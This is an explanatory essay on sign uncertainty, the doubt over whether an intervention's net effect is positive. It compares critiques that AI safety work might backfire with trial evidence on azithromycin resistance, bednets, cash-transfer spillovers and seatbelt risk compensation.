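# Sign uncertainty in global health, animal welfare and climate interventions, compared with AI safety

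## What sign uncertainty is and why it is raised against AI safety

Sign uncertainty is doubt about whether an intervention's total effect is good or bad. The term refers to the plus or minus sign of a number. Most doubt about charities and public programmes concerns the size of the effect. A vaccination drive might save a hundred lives or a thousand, and a subsidy might cut emissions a lot or hardly at all. Doubt about size affects how much money a programme deserves and how it ranks against others. Doubt about the sign is a more serious problem for a funder, because if the total effect is harmful, giving the programme more money or running it better increases the harm.

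Critics raise this doubt against AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. A common answer is that global health, animal welfare and climate programmes have the same problem. Whether they do is partly a factual question, and comparing such different programmes requires a shared method of accounting for their effects.

### The offset

Let B be the intended benefit of a programme, and let r be the offset, meaning the share of B that unwanted effects cancel. Then

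$$\text{net value} = B(1 - r)$$

The offset, r, is the share of a programme's benefit that unwanted effects cancel. If r is 0.3, 70% of the benefit remains, and if r is 1, none does. Above 1, the programme backfires, meaning it does net harm. The offset can also fall below zero, when side effects add to the benefit.

So long as B is positive, the chance of net harm is just the chance that r exceeds 1, and B drops out. A programme that might save ten lives or ten thousand has no sign uncertainty whatever if its offset is certainly 0.3. (The formula does break down when the intended benefit fails to appear at all, since any side effect is then an infinite share of nothing. In that case the side effects are the whole effect.)

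If an analyst's beliefs about r follow a normal distribution, the chance of net harm depends on how far the mean is below 1, relative to the standard deviation. In an invented example with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold of 1 is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of net harm is about 0.02%. If the mean is instead 0.9 and the standard deviation 0.8, the threshold is only an eighth of a standard deviation above the mean, and the chance is about 45%. A high mean offset isn't enough to produce a large chance of harm, because with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the programme would almost certainly do a small amount of good.

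Both of the original programmes still do good in expectation, that is, on average across the possibilities, with expected net values of 0.7B and 0.1B. But if the distribution is lopsided, a programme that will probably help can still do harm in expectation. For example, if r has a 60% chance of being 0.5 and a 40% chance of being 3, the expected net value is −0.5B. Odds such as "51 to 49" therefore leave out the size of the possible benefits and harms.

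### Where the doubt comes from

Offsets are easiest to handle when they are measured in the same unit as the benefit. If a carbon tax prevents 100 tonnes of emissions at home and causes 30 tonnes abroad, the offset is 0.3 of the benefit, and measuring both figures settles the sign of the tax's effect on emissions. The figures may be hard to measure and people may dispute them, but better data should narrow the disagreement.

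Data can't do this alone when the harm falls in a different unit from the benefit. Imagine a health programme that adds 50 years of human life, and suppose that the people it saves eat enough meat to require 500 extra years of chicken life on farms. (Again, the numbers are made up.) To get an offset, somebody has to supply an exchange rate, w, between the two. With S for the harm in its own unit,

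$$r = \frac{wS}{B}$$

and r exceeds 1 whenever w is greater than B/S, which here is 0.1. So the programme does net harm if a year on a chicken farm is more than a tenth as bad as a year of human life is good. Two people could agree on every fact about the programme, and about chicken farms, and still disagree about the sign.

The remaining source of doubt is long-run effects that nobody measures, such as what the people saved by a programme go on to do, how many descendants they have, and how a policy shifts politics a century later. The safe-looking programme from before had a mean offset of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose we add to r an independent long-run term that is as likely to help as to hurt, also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The expected net value stays at 0.7B, but the chance of net harm rises from 0.02% to about 44%.

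The two figures differ only because the analyst counted more of the programme's consequences in the second. Any quoted odds of doing good are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which consequences they cover. It also matters a great deal whether anyone is justified in assuming that the long-run term averages out to zero. Philosophers who doubt this speak of complex cluelessness, which means having specific reasons to expect large indirect effects in both directions and no justified way to weigh them.

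### The critique of AI safety

Holden Karnofsky, who works at the AI company Anthropic and cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has given one of the bluntest statements of the critique from inside the field. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025 for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked him whether people doing well-defined safety projects could be reasonably confident of a benefit, with at least a 60% chance of helping against 40% for a neutral or harmful result, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky said, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49", and expected the figure to approach "50+ε%" as people learned more about the considerations they had missed.

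Karnofsky's "fifty per cent plus epsilon" puts the chance that AI safety work does good just above even, and he went on to call AI safety a great cause and one he is excited to work in. Out of context, the remark can be misread as a claim that the work probably does harm. In the formula, if r is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8, odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a mean offset of about 0.8, and odds of 51 to 49 to a mean offset of about 0.98. At near-even odds, then, unwanted effects cancel nearly all of the expected benefit.

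His reasoning was that AI work affects many things at once. For instance, reducing the chance of an AI takeover can raise the chance of a takeover by the wrong humans, and a promising technique can draw people away from a better one or give them a false sense of security.

The time span discussed in the interview matters for any comparison with other causes. Karnofsky was talking about people who hope to improve the next several billion years, and he thinks anybody who is confident of doing so is wrong. Wiblin suggested that over 20 to 50 years, the odds of helping rather than harming might be nearer 60 to 40 for work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or on security, although he also thought most of this work would turn out not to matter either way. Karnofsky more or less agreed that a narrower aim makes 60 to 40 more reasonable.

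The other qualification is that he was describing one person's choices. Wiblin objected that doubling all the safety work in the world surely had better than a 51% chance of helping, and Karnofsky agreed, since a bigger sample reduces the noise. This holds if the projects fail independently, or at least not all together, which is a strong assumption. If each project independently has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm, a thousand projects do net good with a probability of about 73%, and ten thousand with a probability of about 98%. But if they all rest on the same mistaken belief (say, that human control of the future is better than the alternative), adding more of them doesn't help.

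Karnofsky's remark is one man's judgement, not based on any measurement. His wife is a cofounder and the president of Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in the company. He could be seen as speaking against his own interest, since he was doubting work like his own. But near-even odds for everybody could also be convenient for someone whose critics accuse his employer of making things worse. The remark is best taken as a sign that the critique has serious adherents among the people it targets.

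Funders of AI safety have the same worry. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who spends heavily on AI safety, was asked in an online discussion whether the safety work he funded had made up for the extra competition the companies brought. He replied that "sign uncertainty sucks" and that the subject keeps coming up in debates at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme through which he gives away much of his money.

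Writing from outside the field, Ball (2022) asked in *What I want from long-termists* that people who try to improve the far future admit they don't know whether their actions will have a positive or negative impact. His example was a campaign to slow down AI in the United States so that researchers would have to deal with alignment. Such a campaign might let an unfettered Chinese system take the lead. Ball doesn't believe that AI threatens humanity, but he argued that even someone who does should find it hard to be confident of helping.

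A stronger version of the critique concerns the expected value, not just the odds. Anthony DiGiovanni, who collected recent warnings about backfire in *Quotes*, doubts that anyone can weigh the downsides of these interventions against the upsides precisely enough to call them positive or negative in expectation without making an arbitrary choice. If he is right, Karnofsky claims too much with "50+ε%", because the epsilon is a guess. A donor can justify a gamble with an expected value of 0.1B, but has no basis for a decision if the sign of the expected value depends on an arbitrary choice.

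### The reply that other causes share the problem

Wiblin raised the usual reply with Karnofsky, asking whether AI work was really more prone to accidental harm than global health or animal welfare, given that people can back the wrong idea or make enemies in any field. The two parts of Karnofsky's answer support different conclusions.

He thinks AI does have more of what he called "directional ambiguity". In global health, nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, while in AI some coalition is working for the exact opposite of whatever a given person is trying to do. But he thinks the bigger issue is how broad a range of effects is counted. If you judge distributing malaria bednets by its effects on all future generations, he said, the sign is very close to 50/50 too.

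The reply has two readings. On the strong reading, sign uncertainty is equally deep in every field and people in AI safety just talk about it more, so it gives a donor no reason to prefer bednets to AI safety. On the weaker reading, AI safety does have more sign uncertainty, but health, animal and climate programmes have a good deal more than their reputations suggest, because few people bring it up. The critique would then keep only some of its force.

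How openly people voice doubts about doing harm is a poor guide to how much doubt is warranted, as an observation by Tallinn shows. He wrote that startup investors extremely rarely worry that a company might do more harm than good, and that he couldn't recall a single case outside AI, though he allowed that he might be forgetting some. He added that investors and founders with such doubts find it harder to raise money. Such worries would be rare outside AI if AI were a special case, but also if harmful startups were common and nobody in the business had a reason to look for them.

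The strong reading gets most of its plausibility from measuring outcomes over a billion years, where the unmeasured term outweighs everything else, as in the 44% example. Over a few decades, where consequences can be counted, it needs support from data. A comparison isn't useful if it judges AI safety by the fate of all future beings but bednets by deaths averted this year, or if it switches to the longest time span only when bednets come up.

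### What each kind of evidence can show about a sign

A randomised trial assigns an intervention by lottery, so the groups differ only by chance. It can therefore establish the sign of an average effect, but only for the outcomes, people and period that the researchers followed. *Natural Experiments*, an overview of methods in public health, reports that investigators have preferred this design since the 1950s. No other method is as good for offsetting effects that are measured in the same unit and that a trial can capture.

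A natural experiment uses an event outside the researcher's control that exposes some people and not others. It can show the sign of effects that are too large, too slow or too incidental for a trial to detect, but it leaves more doubt about what caused them. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* says the method can be used to study very long-term outcomes and outcomes that weren't the main purpose of a policy. Offsets tend to appear in those outcomes. The method's weakness is selective exposure, meaning that the people a policy reached may already have differed from everyone else in ways that affect the outcome. *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health* acknowledges that some ambiguity about the strength of the causal claims will always remain.

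A model, whether of an economy or the atmosphere, derives the consequences of its assumptions. It can therefore show which assumptions make r exceed 1, but can't by itself show whether they are true. When models of the same policy give opposite signs, researchers have to measure whatever the models assume differently.

A rough estimate multiplies a few guessed quantities together. It can show how large one of them would have to be for the sign to flip, as with the chicken-farm exchange rate of 0.1, but it can't show whether the true value is above or below that threshold.

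## Randomised trials of antibiotics, bednets and cash transfers

Researchers in West Africa gave antibiotics to whole communities of mostly healthy children in large randomised trials, then measured how many died and how far resistant bacteria spread. Few other health programmes have had both their benefit and their main feared harm tested in the same randomised design.

The drug is azithromycin, a macrolide antibiotic. It attaches to the ribosome, the part of a bacterial cell that builds proteins. In a large population of gut bacteria, some already carry genes that protect them. One of these genes, *ermF*, codes for an enzyme that alters the ribosome so that macrolides no longer work well. A dose kills many of the unprotected bacteria, the protected ones multiply in their place, and children pass them on to each other. The gene can also move from one bacterial species to another. This doesn't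 harm a child who stays well, but it can lead to deaths if somebody later catches a resistant infection and the treatment fails, or if the programme itself stops working.

### What MORDOR and AVENIR found

*Mass azithromycin distribution for reducing childhood mortality in sub-Saharan Africa* (Keenan, Bailey and colleagues, 2018) reported the first of the big trials, known as MORDOR. The trial randomly assigned 1,533 communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania to receive either azithromycin or a placebo, offered to every child aged 1 to 59 months twice a year for two years. Mortality was 13.5% lower in the treated communities, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 6.7% to 19.8%. Most of the effect came from Niger, where child mortality was by far the highest and treatment cut it by 18.1%. The reductions in Malawi and Tanzania were 5.7% and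 3.4%, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

The trial counted deaths from any cause, so its total would include any deaths that azithromycin caused, whether through resistance or an unforeseen side effect. The 13.5% reduction is therefore already a net figure for these children over these two years. Keenan and colleagues warned that resistance could shrink or even reverse the benefit, but they saw no sign of this during the trial. The estimated reduction rose from 7% in the first six months to 22% in the last six, although a trend of that size could be due to chance.

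A second trial, AVENIR, ran in 3,000 communities in Niger from 2020 to 2023 and tested two ways of distributing azithromycin. One group of communities gave it to all children aged 1 to 59 months, a second gave it only to infants aged 1 to 11 months and gave older children a placebo, and a third gave all children a placebo. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *Trial supports mass azithromycin distribution to all kids under 5* that treating all under-fives lowered their mortality by 14%, from 13.9 to 11.9 deaths per 1,000 child-years. When only infants were treated, infant mortality was 6% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

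Doan, Yan and colleagues published the resistance results in March 2026, in *Mass azithromycin distribution and antibiotic resistance in the gut and nasopharynx*. They took swabs from about 4,400 children in 150 of the communities, six months after the fourth round of treatment, then pooled the swabs by village and measured how much genetic material for macrolide resistance each pool contained. Gut samples from villages where all under-fives had received azithromycin contained 1.16 times as much as those from placebo villages (interval 1.06 to 1.28). A single gene, *ermF*, accounted for the increase, at about seven times the placebo level. Resistance to the 20 other classes of antibiotic they checked did not differ between the groups.

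The nasopharynx, the upper part of the throat behind the nose, showed no statistically significant change. This is weak reassurance, because the estimate was 2.14 times the placebo level with an interval from 0.93 to 4.99, which is compatible with anything from a slight fall to a fivefold rise. This is the more worrying of the two gaps in knowledge because the bacteria that cause much childhood pneumonia live in the nasopharynx.

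Counts of resistance genes also don't measure deaths. Doan and colleagues did not grow the bacteria to test whether the drug still killed them, and they say the clinical effect is therefore less clear. In AVENIR, treating all under-fives prevented about two deaths per 1,000 child-years, or about 2,000 deaths a year for every million children. If every death counts equally, the programme does more harm than good only if each year of treating a million children breeds enough resistance to kill more than 2,000 people, of any age and in any country. Nothing in the trials suggests that many deaths, but most of them would occur outside the trials.

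### The dispute over treating only infants

The World Health Organization (WHO) had to decide on mass azithromycin distribution before AVENIR reported. In its 2020 guideline, WHO recommended against mass treatment as a general policy for poorer countries, but judged that the infant lives saved in some high-mortality settings outweighed the potential harms, according to CIDRAP's *WHO recommends targeted approach for mass distribution of azithromycin*. It told countries to consider the programme only for infants aged 1 to 11 months. The guideline applied to places in sub-Saharan Africa with more than 60 infant deaths, or more than 80 deaths under the age of five, per 1,000 live births, according to *Effect of Biannual Azithromycin Distribution to Infants on Community Gut Resistome* (Coulibaly, Yan and colleagues, 2025).

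The reasoning for treating only infants was sensible given the evidence at the time. In MORDOR, babies aged 1 to 5 months had the largest reduction in mortality, at 25%. Infants are also a small share of under-fives, so treating only them would expose far fewer bacteria to the drug. But the difference between age groups in MORDOR could have been due to chance, and no one had tested treating infants alone.

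Three trials have now tested giving azithromycin only to infants, and none found a clear benefit. One was the infant-only group in AVENIR. Of the other two, LAKANA, in Mali, recorded more deaths. Haidara, Adubra and colleagues (2025) reported its results in *Mass Azithromycin Provision for Infants in Mali and Survival*. They assigned 1,151 villages to placebo, azithromycin twice a year or azithromycin every three months, and treated about 149,000 infants. The infant death rate was the same with twice-yearly treatment as with placebo (ratio 1.00, interval 0.83 to 1.19). With quarterly treatment the ratio was 0.93, and the interval also included no effect.

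In *Integration of azithromycin mass administration to 1–11-month-old children*, Yago-Wienne, Toure and colleagues (2026) report adding azithromycin to an existing vitamin A campaign that reached some 300,000 children in Burkina Faso. The mortality ratio was 1.04, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.46, so the data are still compatible with a cut of a quarter in infant deaths. They argue that WHO should revisit its guideline, but their trial gives little support for any conclusion about infants. They had planned for 10 deaths per 1,000 child-years and recorded about 2.5, which left them a 10% chance of detecting the 16% reduction they were looking for. LAKANA had a milder form of the same problem, because infant mortality in Mali was about half what the researchers had first assumed.

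AVENIR is better evidence against restricting azithromycin to infants, because it compared the two policies directly. Infants died 17% less often in communities where older children also got the drug than in communities where only infants did, probably because toddlers and older siblings spread many of the infections that kill babies. Arzika, Amza and colleagues (2025), in *Spillover of Azithromycin Mass Drug Administration and Child Survival*, attributed about three quarters of the total reduction in infant deaths to treating children over one, though the interval runs from 27% to 99%. Infants who lived with a treated older child gained more than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant.

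The restriction did keep resistance down. In AVENIR's infant-only communities, gut resistance was 1.04 times the placebo level, and Coulibaly and colleagues found a ratio of 1.05 in the Burkina Faso trial. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1. Juma, Luoma and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of antimicrobial resistance in the LAKANA trial of azithromycin administration*, tested whether azithromycin still worked on two common bacteria, one cultured from the nose and throat and one from the gut. A year after the last round, resistance in the villages treated twice a year was higher than with placebo by 1.0 percentage point in the nose-and-throat bacterium and 1.3 points in the gut bacterium. Both intervals stayed below 10 points, the largest increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept. With quarterly treatment, the differences were about 4 points, and the interval for the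 nose-and-throat bacterium crossed that margin.

A margin of ten percentage points is wide for the gut bacterium, because only about 5% of samples in the placebo villages were resistant. Resistance could have nearly tripled and stayed within the margin. The intervals for twice-yearly treatment are narrower than that, but they don't rule out that resistance in the gut bacterium almost doubled.

The policy chosen for its low side effects therefore has no demonstrated benefit to outweigh them. If the benefit is zero, even a resistance ratio of 1.04 is reason enough not to run the programme. The wider policy has greater side effects, but there is a stronger case that it does good.

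It is also hardly more expensive to run. In a separate trial in Niger, Arzika, Maliki and colleagues (2025), in *Costs, Coverage, and Acceptability of Azithromycin Mass Administration to Children*, found that a round of treatment cost about $197 per community for all under-fives and $177 for infants alone, because health workers have to visit every household either way. Per dose, that came to $1.60 against $8.20. (The figures leave out the drug, which the manufacturer donated.)

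Niger, Nigeria, Burkina Faso and Mali have gone beyond the guideline and now treat all children aged 1 to 59 months, according to Doan and colleagues. WHO also seems to be reconsidering the guideline. An unofficial copy of a notice dated April 2026, attributed to WHO (2026), announces a group to draft updated recommendations.

The evidence for the wider policy is mixed. An earlier trial in Mali and Burkina Faso, reviewed in *Mass drug administration of antibacterials*, gave azithromycin to children aged 3 to 59 months together with preventive malaria drugs and found no reduction in mortality. AVENIR found a reduction where children were also receiving malaria drugs, so the combination can't fully explain the earlier result.

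### Resistance over decades

Nearly all the doubt about the sign of mass azithromycin treatment's net effect concerns what happens after the trials end. Suppose, for illustration, that a programme for a million children prevents 2,000 deaths every year, and that the resistance it breeds causes 100 deaths in the first year, rising by 100 each year. Over a two-year trial, resistance would cancel 7.5% of the benefit. That would lower a measured mortality reduction of 14% by about one percentage point, which no trial of this kind could detect. Yet in year 20 resistance would cause as many deaths as the programme prevented, and after 39 years the total deaths caused would equal the total prevented.

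If the toll instead levelled off at 500 deaths a year, the offset would never exceed 0.25. So the sign depends on whether resistance keeps rising, which two years of data can't determine.

Tom Lietman, who worked on both MORDOR and AVENIR, expects resistance to plateau. He told CIDRAP that children leave the programme when they turn five and are replaced by babies who have never had the drug. Juma and colleagues cite work from Niger that fits his view, in which resistance genes in the gut rose and then seemed to level off after two to three years. But they also cite a study from Malawi in which resistance was still elevated three and a half years after treatment stopped, and may have spread to people who never got the drug. Even if the share of resistant bacteria levels off, deaths may not, because the genes could reach more dangerous species.

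The comparison with placebo also becomes less reliable over time if resistant bacteria spread from treated villages to placebo villages. Earlier trials in the same part of Niger had found two to seven times as much resistance in treated communities as in placebo ones, compared with 1.16 times in AVENIR. Doan and colleagues think the gap narrowed mainly because resistance had risen everywhere, probably through wider use of other antibiotics. If so, azithromycin adds little to existing resistance. But they also say that resistant bacteria may have spread between villages. In that case azithromycin has raised resistance in both groups, and the ratio understates the harm. The follow-up trial, AVENIR II, is meant to measure this spread.

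Once a country treats all its children, it has no placebo group, so researchers can still track resistance but have to infer what would have happened without the programme. The benefit may also be changing. In MORDOR, an 18% reduction in child mortality in Niger prevented about five deaths per 1,000 child-years, while AVENIR's 14% reduction prevented only two because baseline mortality was lower. As baseline mortality falls, a fixed amount of harm from resistance cancels a larger share of the benefit.

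### Bednets and resistant mosquitoes

Insecticide-treated bednets have a similar problem with resistance, but a longer record. *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*, a Cochrane review of randomised trials by Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler (2018), estimated that the nets reduced child deaths from any cause by 17% compared with no nets. Most of those trials took place before resistance was widespread.

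For years, nearly all nets relied on pyrethroids, insecticides that disrupt the nerves of a mosquito that lands on the net. Some mosquitoes have a mutation that makes their nerves less sensitive to pyrethroids, and others produce more of the enzymes that break down the insecticide. Both kinds survive contact with the net and leave more offspring. In its *World malaria report 2025*, WHO counted 48 countries with confirmed pyrethroid resistance, and estimated 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 deaths worldwide in 2024.

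Bednets aren't the only source of selection pressure for resistance. Farmers also spray pyrethroids on crops such as cotton and vegetables, and the residue reaches the water where mosquito larvae grow. Reid and McKenzie (2016), in *The contribution of agricultural insecticide use to increasing insecticide resistance in African malaria vectors*, reviewed 25 recent studies and found that 23 linked farm insecticides to higher resistance. These associations don't show how much resistance comes from farms or from nets, particularly as the same mosquitoes are often exposed to both, but attributing all of it to bednets would overstate the harm that offsets their benefits.

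Manufacturers have responded by adding a second ingredient to nets. Mosha and colleagues (2022) tested three such combinations in Tanzania in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness against malaria of three types of dual-active-ingredient long-lasting insecticidal nets*. After two years, 46% of children in areas with standard pyrethroid nets had malaria parasites in their blood, against 26% in areas where the nets also contained chlorfenapyr, which attacks the mosquito's energy supply instead of its nerves. The other two combinations were not clearly better than standard nets at that point. In Benin, Accrombessi and colleagues (2023) found that the chlorfenapyr nets cut malaria cases in children by 46% over two years.

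These trials show how much protection a better net could add, and perhaps how much standard nets had lost. They can't show whether standard nets now do more harm than good, since no group went without nets. A net whose insecticide has stopped working is still a barrier between a sleeping child and a mosquito, so resistance mostly reduces the benefit towards that of an untreated net. Standard nets would do more harm than good only in the unusual case where the loss of pyrethroids for other uses, such as spraying houses, caused more deaths than the nets had prevented.

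Another worry is that nets only postpone deaths. People in malarial areas build up partial immunity through repeated infection, and a child protected by a net may reach age five with less of it. Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Mosquito Net Use in Early Childhood and Survival to Adulthood in Tanzania*, followed up 6,706 children born between 1998 and 2000. Field workers had recorded whether the children slept under treated nets when they were young, and about two decades later the researchers checked who was still alive.

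Children who had used nets at half or more of the early visits had a 43% lower risk of death over the whole period than those who had used them less. After the age of five, the frequent users died at 0.93 times the rate of the others, whereas a higher rate would be expected if nets only postponed deaths. The interval, 0.58 to 1.49, is too wide to rule out a higher rate, but deaths are much rarer after five than before, so even a sizeable increase would probably have offset only part of the earlier reduction in deaths.

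Because this was a cohort study rather than a trial, families who used nets may also have been richer or quicker to see a doctor, and statistical adjustment can't remove all such differences. But the study is still fairly good evidence on whether nets merely postpone deaths, and no ethics committee would now approve a trial that denied children nets for 20 years.

### Cash transfers and the people who don't receive them

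The possible harm from cash transfers falls mainly on recipients' neighbours. If poor households in a village have more to spend, traders may raise their prices, leaving families who got nothing worse off. Those families may also resent the transfers. A trial that compares recipients with non-recipients in the same village would not detect these losses, and they would make the programme look more successful.

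*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in Kenya designed to avoid that mistake. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households. The researchers chose by lottery which of 653 villages would receive transfers, and varied the share of treated villages from one area to the next to trace effects across village boundaries. At its peak, the money amounted to over 15% of the local economy.

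Prices rose by only about 0.1% on average. Recipients spent their money at local businesses, which then paid more in wages, and households that received nothing also ended up consuming more. These indirect effects therefore added to the direct gain in consumption instead of offsetting it. Each dollar of transfers raised local economic activity by roughly $2.50, an estimate with a wide margin of error.

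*Your Gain Is My Pain* (Haushofer, Reisinger and Shapiro, 2015), which studied an earlier and smaller Kenyan trial of GiveDirectly's transfers, found that people's life satisfaction fell when their neighbours became richer, and that this loss more than cancelled the gain in satisfaction from the transfers. However, the effect faded with time, and the larger trial did not find a comparable loss among non-recipients. Even if the result is taken at face value, the programme's overall effect is negative only for someone who gives most of the weight to life satisfaction and very little to extra food and income.

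*Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children* (Filmer, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) examines a government programme in the Philippines that paid poor families if they sent their children to school and health checks. The programme raised the prices of eggs, fresh fish and other perishable, protein-rich foods, especially in villages where most families qualified. It improved nutrition among children in eligible families, but stunting (being very short for one's age because of poor nutrition) rose by about 11 percentage points among young children in families that didn't qualify.

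Whether a village's children are worse off overall depends on the share who are eligible. Suppose stunting among eligible children falls by 10 points, a number invented for this example. If 70% of children are eligible, the 11-point rise among the other 30% does about 0.47 times as much harm as the programme does good. If only 30% are eligible, the ratio is about 2.6. But prices rose most where most families were eligible, so each excluded child was harmed most in the villages with the fewest excluded children. A net increase in stunting across a village is therefore less likely than the 11-point rise suggests, though the excluded children were still harmed.

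The size of the cash injection can't explain why Kenya and the Philippines differed, because in both places it exceeded 15% of local income where the programme was most concentrated. The outcome seems to depend on whether supply can rise to meet demand. Kenyan shops and mills could serve more customers with the staff and equipment they already had, but remote Philippine villages couldn't quickly bring in more fresh fish and eggs, which spoil. The Philippine payments also continued for years, whereas the Kenyan ones stopped. This suggests that spillovers turn negative in isolated markets where a programme covers most families and everyone wants more of the same scarce food. That is an inference from a few studies, but programme designers can act on it, for example by including every family in such villages.

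The Kenyan evidence led GiveWell to raise its estimate of the cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly's main programme. In late 2024 it announced that the new estimate was three to four times the old one, partly because it now credited the programme with larger gains to non-recipients. In *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) then collected data on more than 100,000 births in the villages of the Kenyan trial. Among babies born around the time their family received the money, 48% fewer died before their first birthday. The benefit was concentrated among births close to the transfer, and an effect that large from a single payment is surprising and needs to be replicated.

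## Risk compensation after seatbelts, HIV prevention and vaccination

A protective measure can also lose some of its benefit if the people it protects take more risks. A driver wearing a seatbelt may go faster, and someone taking a drug that prevents HIV may stop using condoms. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that it had cancelled the whole benefit of American car safety rules.

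### How protection can increase harm

Driving faster saves time but raises the chance of a crash. A driver who weighs one against the other speeds up until the next minute saved is no longer worth the extra danger. A seatbelt reduces that extra danger by making crashes less deadly, so the driver may go faster. The net effect on deaths depends on how much faster the driver goes.

Let e be the share of harm that the protection would remove if nobody changed their behaviour, and let k be the factor by which people increase their exposure to risk. If harm is proportional to exposure, it ends up at (1 − e)k times its old level, and the offset is

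$$r = \frac{(1-e)(k-1)}{e}$$

Suppose 100 drivers die each year and a device would halve that if driving habits stayed the same. If drivers respond by taking 1.3 times as much risk, 65 die. The device saves 35 lives instead of the expected 50, so the offset, or share of the expected benefit lost, is 0.3. If they take 2.4 times as much risk, 120 die and the offset is 1.4. The device saves no lives on balance if risk doubles, or in general if risk is multiplied by 1/(1 − e), where e is the fraction of deaths the device would prevent if driving habits stayed the same.

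Pedestrians get no protection from a driver's seatbelt, so any increase in reckless driving only harms them. Who bears the added risk matters ethically, as does the total harm. A driver who understands the odds and chooses to speed up is better off by his own standards, even if he is now more likely to die. But the pedestrian had no say, and a driver who overestimates his seatbelt's protection may be making a mistake by speeding up.

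### Peltzman and the seatbelt laws

The rules Peltzman studied date from the mid to late 1960s. They required seatbelts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. In Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalls asking a research assistant to estimate the death rate without the rules and compare it with the actual one. The assistant found no benefit. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) reprints Peltzman's conclusion that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

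In his data, the rules appeared to save some people inside cars but cause more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. He therefore claimed an offset of about 1, which is a weaker claim than backfire.

National death rates over time are poor evidence for risk compensation, because much else about roads and drivers changed in the same years. Other economists also got different answers from similar data. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting but thought the engineering benefit was much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, thought the offset was large, though their estimates were imprecise.

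American states began requiring people to wear seatbelts at different times, starting in December 1984, which made a better test possible. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. They had to account for people being more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which can make seatbelts appear to increase deaths. In a simple comparison across states, higher seatbelt use was associated with more deaths among car occupants.

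The first correction was to compare each state with itself over time and remove changes common to the whole country. This reversed the sign of the estimate, so that higher seatbelt use was associated with fewer deaths. But seatbelt use within a state might also rise because its roads had become more dangerous. The second correction was therefore to use only the changes in seatbelt use caused by the laws, on the assumption that politics and legislative calendars, not road deaths, determined when a state passed its law. This roughly doubled the estimated benefit.

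Each extra percentage point of seatbelt use saved about 136 lives a year. Raising national use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, or 4% to 8% of all traffic deaths. To test for risk compensation, Cohen and Einav looked at pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom seatbelts can affect only by changing how other people drive. After both corrections, seatbelt use had no significant effect on deaths in these groups.

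Two of Cohen and Einav's results leave room for some compensation. The first is that they estimate fewer lives saved than the 5,536 the federal government had expected from the same rise in seatbelt use. They attribute the gap to the government's method of estimating use, but part of it could come from drivers taking risks that mainly endanger themselves. If compensation explained the whole gap, the offset would be between 0.46 and 0.73, which is large but well short of 1.

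The other is an unexplained rise of about 9% in deaths outside cars in states with "primary" laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a seatbelt. The rise disappeared in an analysis of deaths in absolute terms instead of logarithms. Even if the rise were real, it wouldn't change the sign of the net effect. About 35,000 occupants and 5,000 non-occupants died each year, so nationwide primary laws would have saved roughly 2,100 occupants and caused about 440 more deaths among non-occupants, or about 0.2 for each occupant saved.

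*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019, by which time another 21 states had moved to primary laws. Those laws cut occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. Most estimates showed no effect on deaths among people outside cars, but a few showed an increase, mainly when populous states were given more weight.

The evidence for seatbelts may not apply to other safety devices. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) studied individual drivers with airbags and antilock brakes, and accounted for cautious people being more likely to buy them. They found no significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had given up the extra safety for quicker trips, which would be a nearly full offset. This is plausible for antilock brakes, because drivers can feel them working whenever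 they brake hard, whereas a seatbelt does nothing noticeable until a crash.

### Circumcision and PrEP in trials

Male circumcision removes tissue through which HIV can easily enter the body. Three randomised trials in South Africa, Kenya and Uganda found that it cut men's risk of catching the virus by about 50% to 60%. Auvert, Taljaard and colleagues (2005) reported the South African trial in *Randomized, Controlled Intervention Trial of Male Circumcision for Reduction of HIV Infection Risk*. Circumcised men became slightly more sexually active than the others but had 60% fewer infections. As with deaths in the azithromycin trials, the 60% is a net figure, so it already accounts for any infections caused by the extra sexual activity.

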